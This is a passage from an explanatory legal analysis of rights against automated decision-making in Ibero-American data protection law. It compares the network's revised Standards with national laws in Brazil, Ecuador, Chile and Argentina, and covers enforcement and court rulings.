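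Article 2.1.i now gives profiling its own definition, which closely follows the GDPR's and includes the items missing from the 2017 list: personal preferences, interests, location and movements.

The network also strengthened the safeguards. Under Article 29.3 of the RIPD's text, human intervention must be qualified, meaningful and effective. The reviewer must be able to understand the main basis of the system, assess its results critically and depart from them, giving reasons. An employee who cannot see why the program rejected an applicant, or who may not overrule it, does not meet this standard. The explanation must be clear and cover the logic, main criteria, decisive factors and principal consequences for the person. An explanation such as "insufficient risk profile" would no longer be enough, although the article still has no rule on trade secrets.

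A new clause provides that minors should not be subject to significant decisions based only on automated processing unless "reinforced guarantees" exist. One weakness is that the RIPD does not define these guarantees in Article 29. Another is that the clause uses the old word "only", so taken by itself it covers fewer decisions than the general rule. Finally, under Article 29.2, nothing in 29.1 applies when there is an exception, and that includes the minors' clause. For example, if a private school used a program to select 14-year-old applicants and successfully argued that this was necessary for its contracts with them, the applicants would lose the special protection. They would have only the ordinary safeguards in 29.3 and the general rules on children's data in Article 8.

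Article 29.4's ban on discriminatory effects now covers brain data, but its list of grounds still omits sex and age. Article 1.2 partly makes up for the omission of sex by calling on those who apply data protection law to take a gender perspective.

### Decisions authorised by statute

The rewrite keeps the three exceptions and still omits the safeguards when a statute authorises the decision. If a statute lets a welfare agency stop disability payments by algorithm, the claimant has no right under Article 29 to a human review, an explanation or a challenge. The network's 2019 guidelines had recommended more safeguards, and Remolina Angarita's right of explicability would have entitled the claimant to an explanation.

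The revised Article 16.2.j does help the claimant by requiring controllers to tell people about automated decisions, including their logic, significance and consequences. If controllers use AI, they must also describe its role in the decision, the degree of automation, the main variables or criteria, and the system's relevant limitations. This duty does not depend on which exception applies. The claimant could therefore learn that the program compares medical reports with employment records, but not necessarily which entry stopped the payments.

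The rules on impact assessments are more detailed too. Article 41.1 requires an assessment for high-risk processing and now lists AI and predictive systems as examples. Article 41.2 suggests one for exclusively or essentially automated decisions, and for recommendations that could affect access to rights, opportunities or essential services. The welfare agency's program fits this description. If the assessment shows a high risk without suitable countermeasures, the agency must consult the data protection authority before starting the program. However, Article 37.1 still lets states decide whether to adopt this whole chapter of preventive measures.

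Two smaller changes make the rights easier to use. Under Article 34.3.k, a company that supplies an AI system and processes data for a controller must provide enough information about how the system works and where it fails. Without that information, an employer that buys a ranking program could hardly explain the program's results. Article 16.2.i also requires controllers to tell people how to exercise their right concerning automated decisions. But Article 32, which calls for simple and free procedures, still lists only the ARCO rights and portability.

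### Objecting to the use of data for AI

The new Article 28.3 gives people an unconditional right to object when a controller processes their personal data to develop or operate an AI system, whether or not a decision follows. It applies when the controller relies on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that does not require the person's agreement. Under the general rule in Article 28.1, people must give reasons related to their own situation, except for direct marketing, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. If a social network relies on legitimate interests to train a language model on its users' posts, a user can object under Article 28.3 without giving a reason, and the company cannot refuse on the ground that its interests outweigh hers.

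The wording of Article 28.3 probably comes from the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, published six months earlier. The proposal would add an Article 88c to the GDPR on processing "in the context of the development and operation" of AI, with safeguards including an "unconditional right to object". The RIPD does not cite the proposal, but Article 28.3 contains Spanish equivalents of both phrases, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

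The Commission offers this right as part of a compromise, because Article 88c would also confirm that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests. The network adopted the right without that confirmation, so its model is stricter on this point than its likely source. Under Article 12.1 of the 2026 text, AI developers must meet the same three conditions as everyone else: a real and lawful interest, no equally effective but less intrusive alternative, and a balancing of that interest against people's rights.

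The RIPD bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they exercise their functions, so Article 28.3 does not help someone whose records a ministry uses to train a fraud detection system. That person would have to use the general right to object, and the ministry can refuse the objection on compelling grounds. Article 28.3 also does not cover processing based on a contract or on consent, although people can withdraw consent at any time.

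Even where the right applies, an objection may come too late to be fully effective. A company can remove a user's posts from its next training set but may not be able to remove their influence from a model it has already trained. The second paragraph of Article 28.3 acknowledges that deletion or a complete stop is sometimes not technically or materially feasible. It requires reasonable measures to make the right effective but does not specify what the company owes the user if those measures fail.

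## How far have national laws adopted the right?

As of 31 December 2024, 13 of the 22 Ibero-American states had a general data protection law that included a right concerning automated individual decisions, according to Remolina Angarita's comparative study for SEGIB. The study gives percentages of all 22 states, which the last column of the table converts into numbers of states.

| Element of the general law | Share of the 22 states | Number of states |
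|---|---|---|
| Access, rectification and cancellation | 82% | 18 |
| Objection and portability | 68% | 15 |
| Right not to be subject to automated individual decisions | 59% | 13 |
| Impact assessments | 45% | 10 |
| Authority with powers to investigate and sanction | 68% | 15 |
| Independent authority | 36% | 8 |
| Authority with sufficient staff and resources | 27% | 6 |

Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela had no general data protection law, although all four mention personal data in their constitutions. The other 18 states all gave people the rights of access, rectification and cancellation, but five did not include the right concerning automated decisions. In those five, a rejected borrower could ask to see her file and have it corrected, but the general law gave her no way to contest the refusal on the ground that a computer had made it.

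### What the count leaves out

Remolina Angarita recorded whether a law expressly mentions a right, not how strong the right is or whether anyone enforces it. A law that mentions the right in a single sentence therefore counts the same as one with a detailed article that provides for an explanation and human review.

The count also excludes laws for particular sectors, such as credit bureaus and medical records, so a country whose only rule on automated decisions is in such a law is not among the 13. This matters because credit is one of the main uses of automated decisions. Brazil's 2011 law on credit histories, for example, already let consumers ask a lender to review a decision made exclusively by automated means.

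Spain and Portugal raise the total because the GDPR binds them, not because of the Standards. Assuming the study counts both as having the right, 11 of the other 20 states have it.

Two countries have changed their laws since the cut-off date. Paraguay passed a comprehensive law in November 2025. Its 2020 law had mainly concerned credit data, but the study had already counted Paraguay among the 18 states with a general law, which suggests that it used a broad definition of "general". Mexico replaced its data protection laws in March 2025. The new law for the private sector lets people object to automated processing that evaluates them without human intervention and significantly affects them. The same reform abolished INAI, the authority that had drafted the Standards, and gave its data protection work to a government ministry.

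### Brazil, Ecuador and Chile

Lucía, the electrician whose bank refused her a loan for a van, would have different rights in São Paulo, Quito and Santiago.

| | Decisions covered | Exceptions | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Standards, Article 29 | Solely automated, evaluating the person; legal or significant effect | Contract, domestic law, consent | In contract and consent cases | In contract and consent cases |
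| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated; affecting the person's interests | None | Criteria and procedures, except trade secrets | A review, but not necessarily by a human |
| Ecuador, Article 20 | Solely or partly automated; legal effects or harm to fundamental rights | Contract, legal authorisation with safeguards, explicit consent, no serious impact | Yes, unless an exception applies | A right to challenge, but no express right to a human reviewer |
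| Chile, Article 8 bis | Automated; legal or significant effect | Contract, law with safeguards, prior express consent | In all cases | In all cases |

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) of 2018 lets a person request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define a credit profile. Under this article, Lucía could not stop the bank from deciding by computer, but she could request a review afterward. The article has no exceptions, so she could do this whether the bank relied on a contract, her consent or a statute. If a government program stopped someone's benefits under a statute, that person could also request a review, which Article 29 of the Standards would not allow.

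If Lucía asks, the Brazilian bank must also give her clear and adequate information about its criteria and procedures. It may withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination. The Standards do not address what happens when a company withholds trade secrets.

Whether a person must carry out the review was more controversial. The original text required a natural person. In December 2018 President Michel Temer removed this requirement through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but needs later approval by Congress. Congress restored a version of the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in July, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand. Lucía's bank may therefore answer her request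 with another automated check, which would not satisfy Article 29.3.

Ecuador's law of May 2021 covers decisions based "solely or partially" on automated evaluations, so a bank in Quito could not avoid it by having an employee approve every output. The network widened the text of its 2017 Standards in this respect five years after Ecuador's law. Under that law, a person affected by a decision can request a reasoned explanation, the evaluation criteria, and the types and sources of the data. They can also submit comments and challenge the decision, although Article 20 does not require a human to consider the challenge.

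Ecuador's exceptions are more damaging than those in the Standards. All of Lucía's entitlements are part of the right itself, so she loses them all when an exception applies. If she had given explicit consent, she would lose both the explanation and the challenge, whereas Article 29.3 of the Standards preserves both in consent cases. Ecuador gives more protection when the law authorises a decision, because it requires suitable safeguards and the Standards do not. Ecuador also has a fourth exception, for decisions without serious impacts or verifiable risks, and a controller would naturally want to decide in its own favour whether a decision qualifies.

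Chile's legislature adopted the strongest version of the right. Article 8 bis of *Ley Núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024) gives people the right to object to automated decisions, and not to be subject to them, if the decisions have legal effects or significantly affect them. The article omits the word "solely", which helps Lucía against a bank that adds a token employee to the process. The bank could still argue that a decision is not "based on" automated processing if a person seriously considered the application.

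The three exceptions in Article 8 bis resemble those in the Standards, but they do not remove the safeguards. In all cases, including those authorised by statute, the controller must ensure an explanation, human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a review on request. The Chilean text thus closes the most serious gap in Article 29 of the Standards. Read literally, it also extends these safeguards to automated decisions with minor effects, because the paragraph that sets them out does not repeat the requirement of a significant effect.

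Other articles of the same law make the right easier to use. Controllers must publish that they make automated decisions, along with meaningful information about the logic and expected consequences of those decisions. A person can also request information about the logic through the right of access. Under Article 11, controllers have 30 days to answer a request, can extend that period once by up to 30 days, and must give reasons if they refuse. The person can then complain to the new data protection agency. Lucía's bank could not include a waiver in the loan contract, because Article 4 does not allow data subjects to waive their rights.

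### Chile's delayed start

None of this helps Lucía until the law takes effect. It was due to do so on 1 December 2026, but the agency meant to supervise it did not yet have a board. In September 2026, President José Antonio Kast's government asked the Senate to delay the law by one year and to give the board five members instead of three. On 26 October, the Senate's constitution committee shortened the delay, setting the start date at 15 October 2027, according to *Chile's data protection law faces delay to October 15, 2027* (Rijo, 2026).

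The government's main argument for the larger board was that, with three members, one absence leaves two people to make every decision and a second stops the board from acting. Each appointment also needs the support of two thirds of the senators. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), which summarizes the government's proposal, describes a delay that leaves the substantive obligations unchanged, so Article 8 bis will probably keep its present form.

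Congress approved the delay in November. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) gives the agency's absence as one of the reasons. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the bill on 19 November as ready to become law. The last step was publication in the official gazette, and until then, as Rijo noted, the legal start date remained 1 December. If the gazette published the change in time, nobody in Chile can invoke Article 8 bis before 15 October 2027.

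### Where the national wording came from

Several rights of this kind in the region are older than the Standards. Uruguay's 2008 law allowed people to challenge decisions based on an evaluation of traits such as their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct, and to learn the criteria and the program used. Peru's 2011 law contains a similar right. Both are among the laws that followed the EU's 1995 directive.

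In Mexico, national law probably influenced the Standards rather than the other way round. A Mexican law on data held by public bodies, published on 26 January 2017, let people object to automated processing meant to evaluate them "without human intervention" or to predict matters including their "sexual preferences". Both expressions appear in Article 29.1 of the Standards, and neither is in Article 22 of the GDPR. The network approved the Standards five months after Mexico published its law. The most likely explanation is that INAI used the wording of Mexican legislation in its draft of the regional model. Mexico's new law of 2025 repeats the wording, which had by then been in Mexican law for eight years.

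Laws passed after June 2017 are harder to judge because the Standards borrowed so much from the GDPR. If an article in a national law resembles both, that does not show which one the drafters used. Only the points on which the two differ are useful as evidence.

Most of this evidence suggests that Chile drew on the GDPR rather than the 2017 Standards. The heading of Article 8 bis is identical to the Spanish heading of the GDPR's Article 22. The Chilean definition of profiling includes the items from the GDPR's list that the Standards left out, such as location and movements. Chile's national cybersecurity agency (ANCI) told the public in *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025) that the law aligns the country's rules with those of the EU. President Michelle Bachelet's government also sent its bill to Congress in March 2017, three months before the network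 approved the Standards, although legislators had seven more years to consult them.

The right to an explanation is the best evidence that the Standards influenced national laws. Chile and Ecuador both put this right in their articles on automated decisions, as the 2017 Standards do and the GDPR does not. But legislators could also have taken the idea from recital 71 of the GDPR. Ecuador's exception for "explicit" consent follows the GDPR rather than Article 29.2 of the Standards, which uses "demonstrable", and its words "solely or partially" come from neither text.

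Brazil's history is evidence against the Standards having had a strong influence. Its legislators could have used them as a model for a right to human intervention from 2017, but the country ended up with a right to review that does not require a human. Brazil's data protection authority was not yet a member of the network, so the Standards had no obvious advocate in the debate.

### Argentina's transfer clauses and unfinished reform

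Argentina offers the clearest documented use of the Standards by a national authority, but it concerns international data transfers rather than automated decisions. In 2023 the Argentine data protection authority, the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (AAIP), issued Resolution 198/2023, which approves model contract clauses that companies can use to send personal data to countries without adequate protection. The clauses come from the RIPD's *Guía de implementación de cláusulas contractuales modelo*, which Pablo Palazzi prepared for the network.

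The guide's stated basis is Article 36 of the 2017 Standards, which allows transfers under contract clauses with sufficient guarantees. It also takes the clauses' principles, definitions, obligations and data subjects' rights from the Standards. It describes the clauses' structure as similar to that of the clauses the European Commission approved in June 2021. An Argentine exporter that signs the guide's clauses is therefore contractually bound by obligations derived from the Standards.

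This influence is real and required no new statute, but it has clear limits. National law overrides the guide, and a resolution on data exports cannot change the rights Argentines have against a bank or ministry at home.

Those rights still depend on a law from 2000. Its Article 20 bars court rulings and administrative acts that assess a person's conduct from resting solely on a computerised profile, and voids any that do. The article does not mention private companies. This is almost the reverse of Article 29, which protects people least against the state. In 2019 the AAIP partly filled the gap by interpreting the right of access to include an explanation of the logic behind harmful decisions based solely on automated processing. Under that interpretation, Lucía is entitled to an explanation but not to human review.

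The AAIP drafted a replacement for the whole law, and the government sent it to Congress in 2023. The bill lapsed in 2026, and the legislator Agustín Rossi reintroduced it on 16 July, according to Marval's *New Bill to Replace the Data Protection Law* (2026). The bill would give people a right not to be subject to decisions based wholly or partly on automated processing if the decisions have legal effects, significantly affect them or lead to discrimination. It would also give them meaningful human review. The bill was still under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Law (Bill No. 3397-D-2026)* (2026).

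The bill's definitions contain a more specific trace of the Standards. The Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Ley de Protección de los Datos Personales* (2026) defines sensitive data as data about a person's intimate sphere, or data whose misuse could cause discrimination or a serious risk. It then lists examples, ending with genetic data and biometric data that uniquely identify someone. The definition in the 2017 Standards has the same structure and much of the same wording. The first half goes back to a Mexican law of 2010 and the phrase about biometric data to the GDPR, but the Standards had already combined them, and the Argentine drafters are unlikely to have done so independently.

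On automated decisions, though, Argentina's 2023 bill draws on sources other than the Standards. Its definition of profiling follows the GDPR's list and adds ethnicity and gender. The bill also covers partly automated processing, which Article 29 of the Standards did not cover in 2017. Peruzzotti (2024), in *Actualidad en materia de protección de datos personales en Argentina*, describes the bill as strongly inspired by the GDPR. A competing 2026 bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Ley de Protección Integral de Datos Personales*, names the Council of Europe's modernised Convention 108 in its first article. Argentine bills thus draw on two European models as well as the Standards.

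### Enforcement

The region's enforcement bodies are weaker than its legislation. Only eight of the 22 states in Remolina Angarita's count require their data protection authority to be independent. Ecuador passed its data protection law in 2021 but had no superintendent to supervise it until 2024. Where an authority is missing or weak, the courts are the main alternative.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ruled on automated credit scoring in 2014, three years before the Standards and before the LGPD existed. It held that lenders could use scores without the consumer's consent, but that consumers could ask which personal information and sources had gone into the score. The court based its ruling on consumer law and the 2011 credit law.

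The court applied Article 20 of the LGPD in June 2024, in a case about a driver whom a ride-hailing platform had removed (REsp 2.135.783). The driver wanted his account back and compensation, and complained that he had been unable to defend himself. The court treated the information about his conduct on the platform as personal data. It rejected his appeal, but held that a driver may request a review of an automated removal, and that the platform must tell him the reason and let him respond. It also accepted that a platform may suspend a driver immediately for sufficiently serious conduct and hear his defence afterwards.
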